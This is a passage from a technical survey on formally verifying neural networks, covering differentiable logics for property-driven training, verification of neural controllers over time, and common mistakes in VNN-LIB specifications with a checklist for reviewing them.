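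A developer can add this loss to ordinary training or use it to fine-tune a trained network. Besides DL2, Vehicle offers four fuzzy logics: Gödel, Łukasiewicz, product and Yager. Depending on the logic, the compiler can turn any well-typed specification into a loss. This presumably includes specifications that Vehicle can't send to a verifier, such as those with an "exists" inside a "for all".

Daggitt and colleagues say they have proved in Agda that the loss and the verifier queries are equivalent "in some general sense". The phrase is vague, but it can't mean that a low loss implies successful verification, because they also say that training does not guarantee the property.

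### What a good translation needs

Ideally, the loss would be zero exactly when the property holds. This is true in DL2 but not in Łukasiewicz logic. If the network violates two comparisons by 0.4 and 0.5, their degrees of truth are 0.6 and 0.5. Joining them with the first "or" gives min(1.1, 1) = 1, so the loss is zero even though both comparisons are false.

Capucci, Atkey and colleagues (2026), in *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic*, consider even DL2's guarantee of little use because the loss is never exactly zero in practice. That claim is too strong for a single input, where the DL2 loss is exactly zero whenever the property holds. But the average over a training set will rarely be zero, and the guarantee doesn't define what a loss of 0.01 means. In DL2, it could come from one comparison violated by 0.01, or from an "or" of two comparisons each violated by 0.1.

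The loss should also respond to every part of an "and", a feature called shadow-lifting, so that training can improve all the parts at once. DL2's sum has this feature while the parts are violated, but min does not.

Logically equivalent formulas should have the same loss, but in DL2 their losses can differ. Repeating a condition doubles its loss, so a specification that states a limit twice gives it twice the weight. For example, "A and (B or C)" means the same as "(A and B) or (A and C)", but if the losses of A, B and C are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the first version has a loss of 0.16 and the second has a loss of 0.12.

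No logic can satisfy all of these wishes. Varnai and Dimarogonas proved in 2020 that a formula for "and" cannot be shadow-lifting, give the same result when a condition is repeated (A and A = A), and give the same result however the author groups the conditions. If shadow-lifting means that the result strictly increases with each part, the proof takes only a few lines:

1. Regrouping gives A and (A and B) = (A and A) and B = A and B.
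2. The left side combines A with "A and B", and the right side combines A with B. Because the result strictly increases with the second part, equal results mean that "A and B" = B.
3. The same argument from the other side gives "A and B" = A.
4. A and B would therefore always have to be equal.

Each logic gives up at least one of the three:

| Formula for "and" | Repetition makes no difference | Grouping makes no difference | Shadow-lifting |
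|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum (Gödel) | Yes | Yes | No |
| DL2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Łukasiewicz, first "and" | No | Yes | No |
| Product (A × B) | No | Yes | Yes |
| STL | Yes | No | Yes |
| Quantitative linear logic | Nearly | Yes | Yes |

Varnai and Dimarogonas proposed STL, a logic based on signal temporal logic, which is a language for requirements over time. Affeldt and colleagues checked many such features with the theorem prover Rocq. They found and fixed errors in earlier published work, including missing parts of the shadow-lifting proofs.

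### Quantitative linear logic

Capucci and colleagues start from linear logic, in which a proof can't freely reuse or discard its assumptions. Their quantitative linear logic (QLL) uses smooth versions of maximum and minimum:

- a ≤ b becomes a − b
- A and B becomes (1/p) ln(e^(pA) + e^(pB))
- A or B becomes −(1/p) ln(e^(−pA) + e^(−pB))
- not A becomes −A
- A implies B becomes B − A

A loss of 0 or less counts as true, so a satisfied property still has a gradient. The hardness p controls how closely "and" approximates the maximum of the two losses and "or" approximates the minimum. Repeating a condition adds (ln 2)/p to its loss, which is 0.14 for p = 5 and approaches zero as p grows.

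For the classifier with scores 0.1, 0.8 and 0.7, the comparisons have losses of 0.7 and 0.6. With p = 5, "and" combines these into a loss of 0.795. The derivative of the combined loss is −1 with respect to y0, 0.62 with respect to y1 and 0.38 with respect to y2, so training acts on both comparisons, but more strongly on the one with the larger loss.

In QLL, the loss for "A implies B" is B − A, which counts as true when B is at least as true as A. The implication can therefore count as false even when A and B are both true. For example, if A has a loss of −3 and B has a loss of −1, then B − A is 2, which counts as false. The formula "not A, or B" is closer to the usual meaning of "implies". One displayed equation in *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic* appears to swap the formulas for "and" and "or", but the paper's Vehicle listing has them the right way round.

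That listing defines the whole logic in about 20 lines of Vehicle, so users can train with a logic that isn't built into the compiler.

### What the adequacy result means

Capucci and colleagues claim the first "quantitative adequacy" theorem for a differentiable logic. They convert a loss L into a degree of satisfaction, e^(−L), so a loss of 0 gives 1 and lower losses give more. They then build a formal proof system whose axioms are the network's outputs and the labels at one input. Proofs in this system have a strength, which is a number, and the theorem states that the degree of satisfaction equals the strength of the best proof of the property. (If no single proof is the best, it is the limit that the proofs approach.)

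For the classifier, the loss of 0.795 gives a degree of 0.45. The theorem gives that degree a meaning, whereas DL2's guarantee covers only a loss of exactly zero. The theorem also supports the idea that lowering the loss increases the degree of satisfaction.

The adequacy result is weaker than its name might suggest. Capucci and colleagues also derive a yes-or-no version, in which a property is satisfied if its degree is above 0. But the degree, e^(−L), is above 0 for every finite loss L, so a property that only compares network outputs would always pass. The useful threshold is a degree of 1, which corresponds to a loss of 0.

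The zero threshold is exact only when "and" and "or" are the true maximum and minimum. Training uses smooth versions instead. With p = 5, the smooth "or" of two false comparisons, each with a loss of 0.1, is −0.04, which counts as true. The smooth "and" can count a true statement as false, but not the reverse. For a ten-class classifier, it can add up to (ln 9)/5 = 0.44 to the largest of the nine losses, so a network may need a clear margin before its loss drops below zero.

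The theorem also applies to one input at a time. Capucci and colleagues handle "for every input" outside the logic, by searching for the worst input, and leave adding it to the logic for future work.

### Attacks and proofs after training

Flinkow and colleagues tested whether training with each logic leads to more successful proofs. They trained networks on handwritten digits (MNIST), photographs of clothing and footwear (Fashion-MNIST), and 28 by 28 pixel colour images of dice. After training, they attacked each network with AutoPGD, a version of PGD that chooses its own step sizes, and counted the test images for which the attack found no violation. Then they used Vehicle and Marabou to search for proofs on a random subset of test images, with a limit of 30 seconds per image.

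These are the average percentages over five training runs for classification robustness on MNIST, where each pixel can change by up to 0.2:

| Training | Correct labels | Attack found no violation | Proved | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 97.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DL2 | 97.1 | 70.4 | 10.4 | 26.4 |
| Gödel | 97.5 | 94.7 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Łukasiewicz | 97.6 | 92.3 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Product | 97.6 | 94.3 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
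| Yager | 97.5 | 93.3 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| STL | 97.7 | 68.5 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| QLL | 96.1 | 67.7 | 46.0 | 30.0 |

The fuzzy logics look best under attack and worst under verification. For the Gödel networks, the attack found violations on about 5% of images, but Marabou found them on more than 99%. This is probably because each attack tried to maximize the loss of the logic used in training. Where a fuzzy loss is flat, the search stops early and reports no violation. The attack results therefore partly reflect how hard each loss is to search, so they don't allow a fair comparison between logics.

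The other three properties were:

- Clothing and footwear: no item of clothing scores higher as a type of footwear than as its true class, and vice versa (changes of up to 0.1).
- Dice: for each pair of opposite faces, the network reports exactly one as visible (changes of up to 4/255).
- Score threshold: the true digit's score stays above a fixed value (changes of up to 0.1).

The table gives the percentage of images with a proof, followed by the standard deviation across the five runs:

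| Property | Data only | DL2 | STL | QLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification robustness | 0.0 | 10.4 ± 21.6 | 0.0 | 46.0 ± 23.2 |
| Clothing and footwear | 19.0 | 31.0 ± 19.0 | 25.8 ± 11.9 | 87.2 ± 12.3 |
| Dice | 6.2 ± 6.2 | 3.2 ± 3.0 | 10.6 ± 9.1 | 14.7 ± 10.3 |
| Score threshold | 2.0 ± 1.9 | 24.2 ± 10.3 | 93.4 ± 9.4 | 93.4 ± 9.4 |

QLL's advantage is clear for clothing and footwear, and large but variable for classification robustness. For the dice, the differences between QLL, STL and data-only training are within the variation between runs, and DL2 and all four fuzzy logics did slightly worse than data-only training. QLL also somewhat reduced accuracy. On Fashion-MNIST, for example, the network trained with QLL labelled 85.2% of images correctly, against 87.4% for data-only training.

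The score-threshold property gives the best evidence about causes because it contains no "and" or "or". STL and QLL use the same formula for this property and, as expected, had identical results. DL2 differs only in replacing negative losses with zero, and its proof rate was about a quarter of theirs. This fits the example in which the search for a worst input could not leave a point with zero loss. For the other properties, Flinkow and colleagues say they can't separate the effect of the range from that of the formulas for "and" and "or".

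Two claims in their introduction don't match this table. They say QLL had a substantially higher proof rate than every other logic on every constraint, but it tied with STL on the score threshold. They also give 97.4% for clothing and footwear instead of the table's 87.2%, possibly from a run with different settings.

The data-only networks are also a weak baseline because they had no adversarial training, the standard method of training on worst-case inputs. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the logic and how much from the search for bad inputs. Flinkow and colleagues describe the tests as "purely demonstrative", since the networks, data sets and properties are too simple to represent real applications.

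### A low loss is not a proof

Training measures the loss only at the inputs it tries, so a violation may lie between them even if the loss is below zero at every one. The Gödel networks show how many violations a search can miss. Flinkow and colleagues have not proved a bound that would let someone infer from the loss on test data that the property holds. Such a bound would be valuable because verification takes far more computation than evaluating a loss.

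A developer therefore has to verify the network after training and, if verification fails, retrain it with the same specification. Researchers call this cycle continuous verification. Each round changes the weights, so the property has to be checked again even for images where it was already proved.

The cycle is not guaranteed to end. In a network trained with QLL for classification robustness, Marabou still found counterexamples for about 24% of the digits and timed out on another 30%. More training might help with the counterexamples. The network may already satisfy the property on the undecided digits, so a longer time limit or a different verifier might be enough for those.

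## Specifying controllers that act over time

A verified property of a network usually concerns a single decision, but a controller makes a series of decisions, each of which changes the situation it faces next. VNN-LIB cannot express a requirement about that whole process, such as "the car never leaves the road". A query contains a fixed number of network runs, whereas "never" covers an unlimited number. The car's position also depends on the wind and on how the car moves, and a query has no variables for quantities outside the network. The car keeps moving between decisions, so it could leave the road and return before the network runs again.

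Vehicle has the same limit because it reasons only about networks. Its documentation page *Exporting a specification to an ITP* describes staying on the road as a temporal property of a model of the entire system. Proving such a property also requires a model of the car, and the available methods differ in how much of the model they cover and for how long.

### A car with one state variable

Suppose a car's only state is its distance x from the centre of the road, in metres, with negative numbers for the left side. The road ends at −3 and 3. Once a second, the network reads x and returns a correction u, and the wind adds a push w of at most 0.5 metres in either direction:

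next x = x + u + w

The car starts within 1 metre of the centre. Its network has three ReLU neurons:

u = 0.5·max(0, −x) − 0.5·max(0, x) + 2·max(0, x − 2)

The first two terms add up to −x/2, so they halve the car's distance from the centre. The third term is a fault that takes effect only beyond 2 metres on the right. At 2.8 metres, the network returns 0.2, which steers the car outwards, and a gust can then take it to 3.5 metres. The car is safe only if none of its starting positions can lead it that far out.

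### Copying the network for a fixed number of steps

The most direct method writes out a fixed number of steps, with one copy of the network for each. In place of the wind, which a query can't declare, the writer requires the second position to be within 0.5 metres of x + u:

```
(assert (<= X1[0] (+ (+ X0[0] U0[0]) 0.5)))
(assert (>= X1[0] (- (+ X0[0] U0[0]) 0.5)))
```

X0 and U0 are the input and output of the first copy, and X1 is the input of the second. The violation is an `or` over all the steps, because being off the road at any one step violates the property.

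An unsat answer covers only the steps in the query. If the network always returned 0, gusts could push the car from 1 metre to 1.5, 2, 2.5 and then 3 metres, which is still just on the road. A four-step query would therefore be unsat even for a controller that never steers, and the query would need a fifth step to expose the problem.

The computation needed to answer a query grows quickly with the number of time steps, because the query contains a copy of the network for each step. Twenty steps with a network the size of ACAS Xu's involve 6,000 ReLU neurons. Copying the network therefore suits short manoeuvres with a natural end, such as parking.

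### Computing the reachable positions

A reachability tool analyzes the network and the plant (the controlled system, here the car) together and computes a set that contains every state the combined system can be in at a given time. The plant model can include differential equations, so the result can also cover the time between the network's decisions.

The simplest version bounds each quantity separately. The car starts with x in [−1, 1], so u is in [−0.5, 0.5]. Adding these ranges and the wind gives [−2, 2] after one step, and repeating the calculation gives [−3.5, 3.5] after two, so the car appears to leave the road. This is a false alarm because the calculation does not account for u being negative whenever x is positive, and the error grows with every step.

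The tools CORA and NNV, which also compete in VNN-COMP, reduce this error by using sets that record how quantities depend on one another. Ladner and colleagues report that CORA uses zonotopes and NNV uses star sets. CORA's developers give the example of a controller that must keep a car at a safe distance over some time horizon.

If the tool treats x + u as x/2, the first step gives [−0.5, 0.5], which the wind widens to [−1, 1], the starting set. Every later step repeats the first, so calculating one step proves that the car stays within 1 metre of the centre forever.

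Daggitt and colleagues note that reachability tools can typically prove safety only for bounded times, rarely more than a few hundred steps. They add that these tools would not help prove their theorem about the car in a crosswind. The wind speed there can change by up to 1 at every step with no overall limit, so the set of reachable states keeps growing and never fits inside an earlier one.

### How ARCH-COMP describes its problems

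ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition for tools that verify physical systems, has a category for neural network controllers. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) distinguishes this category from VNN-COMP because the category's specifications are about the states of a plant model rather than a network's inputs and outputs.

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes an edition in which four tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) attempted 12 benchmarks. The previous edition had five tools and the same number of benchmarks.

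A complete problem of this kind consists of the plant's equations, the network, the time between decisions, the starting states, the time horizon and the requirement. ONNX can store the network, but there seems to be no common file format for the rest, nor a proposal for one comparable to VNN-LIB, so teams write their own versions in code. For example, the JuliaReach team published a separate package, *ARCH2025 AINNCS*, for rerunning its results from the 2025 edition. If two teams entered different times between decisions, they would be verifying different systems, and no parser could detect the difference.

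### Requirements with deadlines

Some requirements involve deadlines, such as returning to within 1 metre of the centre in 3 seconds. Signal temporal logic (STL) is a common notation for them. The requirement that the car stays on the road for the first 10 seconds is

G[0,10] (|x| ≤ 3)

where G means "at every time in this interval". The formula also has a numerical value, which is the smallest value that 3 − |x| takes during the 10 seconds. A positive value means that the car stayed on the road with that many metres to spare, and a negative value means that it left the road.

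If the example car starts at 1 metre and the wind always pushes it 0.5 metres to the right, it stays at 1 metre and the value is 2. With a controller that never steers, the same wind pushes the car to 6 metres after 10 seconds, so the value is −3. STL expresses deadlines with the operator F, "at some time in this interval", which takes the largest value instead of the smallest.

The robustness value helps tools search for violations because it shows which of two safe runs came closer to failing. Breach and S-TaLiRo use it this way. They simulate the system as a black box, so a neural controller needs no special treatment, but they can't prove that no violation exists. CORA can check STL formulas against reachable sets, and in principle this should work for the sets it computes for neural controllers.

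VNN-LIB, CAISAR and Vehicle have no operators for time. When time advances in steps, the writer can expand a formula by hand over copies of the network. The violation of an "at every step" property becomes an `or` over the steps, and the violation of an "at some step" property becomes an `and`.

### Checking that the car never leaves a safe set

Checking a single step can be enough to guarantee that the car stays on the road for any number of steps, if the writer finds an invariant. This is a set of positions that contains all the starting positions, lies within the road, and has no step leading out of it. The car starts in the set, so it is still there after the first step and, by the same argument, after every later one.

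The set from −2 to 2 metres clearly meets the first two conditions. A query with one copy of the network checks the third:

```
(vnnlib-version 2.0)

(declare-network controller
  (declare-input X real [1])
  (declare-output U real [1]))

; the car is within 2 metres of the centre
(assert (>= X[0] -2.0))
(assert (<= X[0] 2.0))

; violation: the next position can be further out
(assert (or
  (> (+ (+ X[0] U[0]) 0.5) 2.0)
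  (< (- (+ X[0] U[0]) 0.5) -2.0)))
```

The answer is unsat, because x + u is between −1 and 1 and the wind adds at most 0.5. If the car moves sideways at a steady speed during each second, it is always between two positions in the set, so it can't leave the road between decisions either.

The writer has to choose a set smaller than the whole road from −3 to 3. For the whole road, the verifier would return sat, perhaps with x = 2.8. The network is wrong there, but the car never reaches that position, so it is not a counterexample to the requirement. Here, any limit from 1 to about 2.33 metres works. With several state variables, finding a set is usually much harder, because it may have to relate them to one another.

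Such relations are often nonlinear. A car's braking distance grows with the square of its speed, so a safe set for cruise control naturally has a curved boundary. This may be why VNN-COMP's 2026 adaptive cruise control benchmark, which involves nonlinear constraints, exists only in VNN-LIB 2.0. Ladner and colleagues had not yet received a description of the benchmark, so readers can't tell from the published results whether its instances are about invariants.

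Daggitt and colleagues left out earlier translations of ARCH-COMP benchmarks because these need nonlinear network specifications, and they say the existing nonlinear solvers could not yet read VNN-LIB 2.0. That obstacle is probably smaller now, since three tools solved at least 49 of the 50 cruise control instances at VNN-COMP 2026.

### Barrier and Lyapunov functions

A barrier function describes a safe set with a formula. For the car, B(x) = |x| − 2 is at most 0 inside the set and positive outside. The same conditions as before can be written in terms of B. It must be at most 0 at every starting position, positive everywhere off the road, and still at most 0 after any step from a position where it is at most 0.

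The function can itself be a neural network, which is useful when nobody can write down a suitable formula. VNN-COMP's cersyve benchmark tests such learned safety certificates on control tasks with two to six state variables. Its ONNX file includes the controller, the plant's dynamics and the safety constraints, so a verifier receives one ordinary network. The query only needs a range for each state variable and two inequalities on the outputs. One requires every state the certificate classes as safe to meet the constraints, and the other requires the next state to be classed as safe too.

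Ordinary verifiers can therefore check a closed-loop property, even in VNN-LIB 1.0. But the physics is in the ONNX file instead of the readable query, and a wrong plant equation would lead to a valid proof about the wrong system. Neither of the two inequalities refers to the starting states, either. A certificate that classified no state as safe would satisfy both, so someone has to check separately that it classifies the system's starting states as safe.

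Daggitt and colleagues object that a learned certificate is itself an unverified network. The objection holds until a verifier has checked the required conditions for every state, as the cersyve queries are meant to do.

A Lyapunov function is used to check a different property, whether the system settles down. It is zero at the target state, positive everywhere else, and decreases at every step. For the car without wind, V(x) = |x| works within 2 metres of the centre, because each step halves it. With wind, the next value can be as high as |x|/2 + 0.5, which is below |x| only if the car is more than 1 metre from the centre. Starting at 2 metres in a steady gust, the car could move to 1.5, 1.25 and 1.125 metres, approaching 1 metre. The query should therefore be whether V can fail to decrease at any position between 1 and 2 metres from the centre, and should exclude positions closer in.

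The lsnc_relu benchmark has queries of this kind for a quadrotor drone that moves in two dimensions. Each query covers a randomly chosen ring of states, c1 < V(x) < c2. A proof for one ring does not apply to the others, so proving stability for a whole region requires proofs for rings that together cover it, as well as an argument for the states near the target. The benchmark also replaces the drone's equations with a small ReLU network trained to approximate them, which avoids sines and cosines. Proofs about this network hold for the real equations only if V falls by more than the approximation error can change it.

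### Proving the car theorem by induction

With a theorem prover, a person can model the plant directly and prove that a network property is sufficient for the system to be safe. The car in a crosswind has four state variables, and each step updates them in this order:

- wind speed: add a shift of at most 1
- position: add the velocity and the new wind speed
- sensor reading: the new position plus an error of at most 0.25
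- velocity: add the controller's output, which depends on the new and previous readings

The network lemma, the property `safe` in the Vehicle specification, is enough to keep the car on the road. It requires |c + 2·s2 − s1| < 1.25, where c is the controller's output, s2 is the current reading and s1 is the previous reading.

To see why, let p1, p2 and p3 be three consecutive positions. The car moved p2 − p1 in the last step. In the next step it moves by the same amount, plus the controller's output and the shift in the wind:

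p3 = 2·p2 − p1 + c + shift

The controller receives readings, not positions. Writing each position as a reading minus its error gives

p3 = (c + 2·s2 − s1) − 2·e2 + e1 + shift

where e1 and e2 are the two sensor errors. The bracket is less than 1.25, the errors add at most 0.75 and the shift adds at most 1, so p3 is less than 3 metres from the centre. If two consecutive positions are on the road, their readings are within 3.25 metres, so the lemma applies and the next position is on the road too. The car starts at the centre and the first shift moves it by at most 1 metre, so the argument covers every step.

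The proof also works when the wind speed and the car's velocity grow without limit, because only their sum affects the position. For example, the wind speed could be 1,000 and the velocity −1,000.

In 2022, Daggitt and colleagues proved this theorem in Agda for a network with over 20,000 nodes. Earlier proofs in Coq, the theorem prover now called Rocq, had used networks of 10 or 20 nodes. The Agda proof could cover such a large network because Agda never handles the network itself, only an unknown function that satisfies the lemma. Daggitt and colleagues admit that the problem didn't need a network nearly that large.

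### Including the physics between decisions

The car theorem covers only the positions at each step. Differential dynamic logic, the basis of the theorem prover KeYmaera X, can also describe continuous movement. For the car with one state variable, the requirement is:

```
|x| <= 1 ->
  [ ( u := f(x);  w := *;  ?(-0.5 <= w & w <= 0.5);  t := 0;
      { x' = u + w, t' = 1 & t <= 1 } )* ]  |x| <= 3
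```

The square brackets mean that |x| ≤ 3 holds after every run of the program inside them. In each round, the network sets u, the wind w takes any permitted value, and the position changes at the rate u + w for up to a second. The star after the round bracket means that the round can repeat any number of times, including zero. Because the movement can stop at any moment within the second, the formula also covers positions between decisions.

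The proof uses only the condition from the safe-set query, which is that x + u is between −1.5 and 1.5 whenever x is between −2 and 2. It doesn't use the network's weights.

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer used differential dynamic logic for neural controllers in 2024. As Daggitt and colleagues describe it, KeYmaera X proved the theorem about the system and the verifier NCubeV proved the property of the network, so the guarantee has no time limit. But the two proofs were joined on paper, and no program checked that they used the same property.

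In their 2026 paper, Daggitt and colleagues joined the two parts in Rocq for a device that gives patients the antibiotic vancomycin. The network receives the drug's current concentration and four facts about the patient, and returns a dose. The concentration must never exceed a limit, which is 30 in the example.

The concentration peaks between doses, so checking it only when the network runs could miss an overdose. In the example, doses are 2 time units apart, but a dose has its greatest effect after about 0.25 units, and its contribution falls to less than a hundredth of that peak by the next dose. The network lemma therefore requires the current concentration plus the peak contribution of the new dose to stay within the limit. The proof also assumes that the effect of all earlier doses is already falling when a new one is given.

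The peak involves exponentials, which the verifier can't handle. The Vehicle specification replaces each with fixed lower and upper bounds, such as 0.4149 and 0.415, and Rocq proves that the true value lies between them. The Rocq proof is about 1,200 lines long.

This is good evidence that the method can handle continuous physics, but the network is only a demonstration, trained with the specification to show that some network can satisfy it. The theorem doesn't require the treatment to work, so a network that gave every patient almost no treatment could also satisfy the specification.

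### Exporting the lemma to a theorem prover

After verification, Vehicle translates the specification into the theorem prover's language. Supporting a new prover took fewer than 1,000 lines of code in the compiler, plus a library for the prover. The provers differ in how they treat the verified property:

| Prover | Form of the network property | Check against the saved result |
|---|---|---|
| Agda | A proof supplied by a macro | Yes |
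| Rocq | An axiom, or a lemma if the user supplies the saved result | Only for the lemma |
| Isabelle | An assumption about an unknown network | No |
| Imandra | An axiom | No |

The check compares the hash of the network file with the one that Vehicle saved, so users don't have to repeat a verification that may have taken hours. According to Vehicle's documentation, Agda may not detect a change to the network during a single session. Isabelle users have to check for themselves that the exported file is up to date. If a user exports to Agda without a saved result, the property becomes an assumption that a verifier may not have proved.

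Agda's library has no standard real numbers, so Vehicle uses rational numbers in Agda. This is sound only if the network has no operations such as tanh. Rocq has much better libraries for continuous physics, and the dosing proof depends on them.

### What the combined proof has to trust

None of these provers checks the verifier's reasoning. Anyone who relies on the combined theorem has to trust the verifier's unsat answer, including its treatment of rounding, and Vehicle's translations into queries and into the prover's language. They also have to assume that the model of the plant is accurate, which no prover can test.

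The second translation may have gone wrong in a published example. The car's readings should be normalised as (x + 4)/8, as they are in the Agda and Imandra files that Daggitt and colleagues print. Their Rocq file has no brackets around the sum, so under Rocq's usual rules it means x + 4/8. Its axiom therefore covers network inputs between −2.75 and 3.75 instead of between 0.09375 and 0.90625. If the compiler produced this file as printed, Rocq would accept an axiom that the verifier never proved. The induction would still succeed, because Rocq treats the network as an unknown function.

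The dosing example has a smaller mismatch. The theorem requires the lemma to hold even when the concentration is at the limit, which is possible only if the network then gives no dose. But the exported properties require a dose above 0 and below 0.001. With the example's values, the concentration could exceed 30 by about 0.00004. This makes no medical difference, but Rocq would not accept the step as printed. Daggitt and colleagues say they had to adapt the specification because of how Marabou handles strict inequalities, and their full proof may close the gap in a way the paper doesn't show.

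Some verifiers can now produce a proof of an unsat answer, and researchers have built a checker for such proofs in Imandra and proved the checker correct. Daggitt and colleagues plan to connect this work to Vehicle. Checking a proof would remove the need to trust the verifier's search, but it would not reveal the missing brackets unless the theorem prover also checked that the verified query matched its own version of the property.

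## Finding errors in a specification before relying on its result

When a verifier answers unsat, no input meets the constraints in the query file. If those constraints are wrong, the answer is still correct for the file, but it looks exactly like a proof of the intended property. Unlike a sat answer, which comes with an input that a reviewer can examine, an unsat answer usually comes with nothing to check.

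### A property that holds for every network

ACAS Xu Property 3 covers relative headings of at least 3.10 radians. It leaves out those of −3.10 or below, although these intruders also fly almost directly towards the ownship. Suppose an engineer notices the gap and rewrites the two heading lines:

```
(assert (>= X_2 0.493380))
(assert (<= X_2 -0.493380))
```

The engineer means that the value can be at either end of the range. But all the assertions in a query must hold at the same time, and no number is both above 0.49 and below −0.49. The input set is therefore empty, and the answer is unsat for all 45 networks. It would also be unsat for a network that advised clear of conflict in every situation.

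When no input satisfies a property's input condition, the property is true for every network, and logicians call it vacuously true. The correct version needs an `or`:

```
(assert (or
  (and (>= X_2 0.493380) (<= X_2 0.5))
  (and (>= X_2 -0.5) (<= X_2 -0.493380))))
```

An instant unsat result for every network would be only weak evidence of an error, because verifiers also prove easy properties instantly.

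A query can be vacuous even when its input bounds are correct. The SAT ReLU benchmark, for example, uses the network's second output to exclude inputs with values other than 0 and 1. If a bug made that output exclude every input, all 100 queries would be unsat, including the 50 whose formulas have a solution.

### Errors that hide violations

A query describes a set of violations. If an error makes this set too small, the verifier can return unsat for a network that violates the requirement.

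Using "and" for "or" has this effect. For a three-class classifier that should choose class 0, these two lines miss every case in which only one wrong class wins:

```
(assert (>= Y_1 Y_0))
(assert (>= Y_2 Y_0))
```

With ten classes, the same mistake limits the search to inputs for which the network ranks the correct class last. The sign of this mistake is an unsat answer at distances where ordinary testing finds misclassified images.

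Confusing strict and non-strict inequalities matters most when outputs often land exactly on a limit. Suppose a network clips its output to the range from 0 to 1, and the requirement is that the output stays below 1:

```
(assert (> Y_0 1.0))   ; wrong: misses an output of exactly 1
(assert (>= Y_0 1.0))  ; right
```

The first line is unsat for any network because clipping prevents the output from exceeding 1. If the requirement were "at most 1", the first line would be correct and the second would produce false counterexamples, all with an output of exactly 1.

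A tool's limitations can lead people to write the wrong inequality in a specification. Ladner and colleagues report that the parser in Agate, a new entrant at VNN-COMP 2026, did not support strict inequalities. Replacing `>` with `>=` for such a tool does not invalidate a proof, because it only adds cases to the query, but any counterexample must be checked against the original strict inequality.

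### Errors that cause false alarms

Leaving out an input bound makes the query too large. Here the ownship's speed has no upper limit:

```
(assert (>= X_3 0.3))
; missing: (assert (<= X_3 0.5))
```

The verifier might return a counterexample with X_3 = 40, which is a speed of 44,650 feet per second (about 30,000 miles per hour). An unsat answer would still be valid, since it covers the intended speeds and more.

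Leaving out part of an output condition can make an unsat answer weaker than intended. If a robustness query for ten classes lists only eight of the nine wrong classes, an unsat answer doesn't rule out the prediction changing to the ninth.

### Errors that replace the question

Four of the common mistakes make the query describe something else entirely, so either answer can be misleading.

The first is failing to negate the output condition. Property 1 limits the clear-of-conflict score to 1,500, or 3.9911 as a raw network output:

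```
(assert (<= Y_0 3.9911))  ; wrong: this is the requirement
(assert (> Y_0 3.9911))   ; right: this is a violation
```

If a specification asserts the limit instead of its violation, the verifier usually returns sat within moments, with a "counterexample" whose score is acceptable. For a network that always exceeded the limit, the verifier would return unsat, and the network would appear to pass. The cruise-control example that Demarchi and colleagues published with VNN-LIB has this error under the competition's convention.

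Taking the highest score for the lowest reverses the four comparisons in Property 3, of which this is one:

```
(assert (>= Y_0 Y_1))  ; wrong: clear of conflict scores higher
(assert (<= Y_0 Y_1))  ; right: clear of conflict scores lower
```

If all four are reversed, the verifier searches for an encounter in which clear of conflict is the *worst* advice. A good network should give that advice a poor score when an intruder is close and approaching, so the verifier will probably return sat. The error then shows up as a counterexample for which the deployed system would correctly advise a turn.

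Wrong normalisation is easy to spot when the author forgot it altogether:

```
(assert (>= X_0 1500.0))
(assert (<= X_0 1800.0))
```

Converted back to feet, the lower bound is about 90 million, or 17,000 miles. A slightly wrong constant leaves no such obvious sign.

Flattening inputs in the wrong order is common with colour images, because some programs store the three colour values of each pixel together and others store each colour as a separate layer. For a 224 by 224 image, these lines are both meant to limit the green value in row 2, column 3:

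```
(assert (<= X_1354 0.55))   ; wrong: assumes colours are together
(assert (<= X_50627 0.55))  ; right for separate layers
```

In a network that expects each colour in a separate layer, X_1354 is the red value in row 6, column 10. If the specification orders the values differently, the query describes a scrambled image, which the network will often mislabel even before any perturbation. The index rules in VNN-LIB 2.0 catch many such errors, but they don't catch swapped rows and columns in a square greyscale image.

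### A review in seven steps

These steps start with the quickest checks:

1. Parse and type-check the file. The *vnnlib* package on PyPI does both and can print each assertion as it read it, so a line that someone commented out by mistake will be missing. Its version numbers are confusing, because releases numbered 1.0 read VNN-LIB 2.0 and release 0.0.1 reads VNN-LIB 1.0. The package can also rewrite a condition as a list of alternatives. A robustness query for ten classes should have nine, and "and" for "or" would leave only one.
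2. Confirm that the input set is not empty. Delete the output conditions and run the verifier, which should answer sat. This shows only that at least one input exists. If a lower and an upper bound are equal, that input is fixed at a single value.
3. Test points for which the right answer is known.
4. Convert every bound back to physical units and show the result to someone who knows the system. For images, save the middle of the box as a picture and look at it.
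5. Break the property on purpose and confirm that the answer changes.
6. Have a second person encode the requirement without seeing the first version.
7. Replay every counterexample on the deployed software. Kaulen and colleagues found in 2025 that the same counterexample could give different outputs on different hardware, so a borderline one needs the real machine.

### Test points for Property 3

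A reviewer can test a point without a network or a verifier by making up an encounter and five scores, substituting them for X and Y, and checking whether they meet every assertion.

For Property 3, suppose the intruder is straight ahead with a relative heading of 3.12 radians and both aircraft fly at 1,000 feet per second. The scores below start with clear of conflict:

| Distance | Scores | Should it meet the query? | A different result suggests |
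|---|---|---|---|
| 1,550 ft | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Yes | Condition not negated, empty input set or wrong constant |
| 1,550 ft | 5, 1, 2, 3, 4 | No | Highest score taken for lowest, or condition not negated |
| 1,550 ft | 2, 1, 3, 4, 5 | No | "Or" for "and", or a missing comparison |
| 1,550 ft | 1, 1, 2, 3, 4 | Yes, if a tie is a violation | `<` for `<=` |
| 1,900 ft | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | No | Missing upper bound or wrong constant |

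The reviewer should normalise the encounters with the deployed software's code. If the test uses the specification author's normalisation constants instead, an error in them affects the test and the query equally and goes unnoticed.

The test distances are close to the limits so that they can reveal small scaling errors. Dividing by 60,760 instead of 60,261 moves the range to about 1,650 to 1,948 feet, so the tests at 1,550 and 1,900 feet would both give the wrong result. A test at 1,700 feet would pass despite the error.

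### Networks with a planted fault

The most direct way to test a specification is to run the verifier on a network that certainly violates the property. For Property 3, this could be a network that ignores its inputs and always gives clear of conflict the lowest score. The verifier must return sat for this network, and unsat for a second network that always gives clear of conflict the highest score. These two runs take almost no time and catch an empty input set, a missing negation and a mix-up of highest and lowest.

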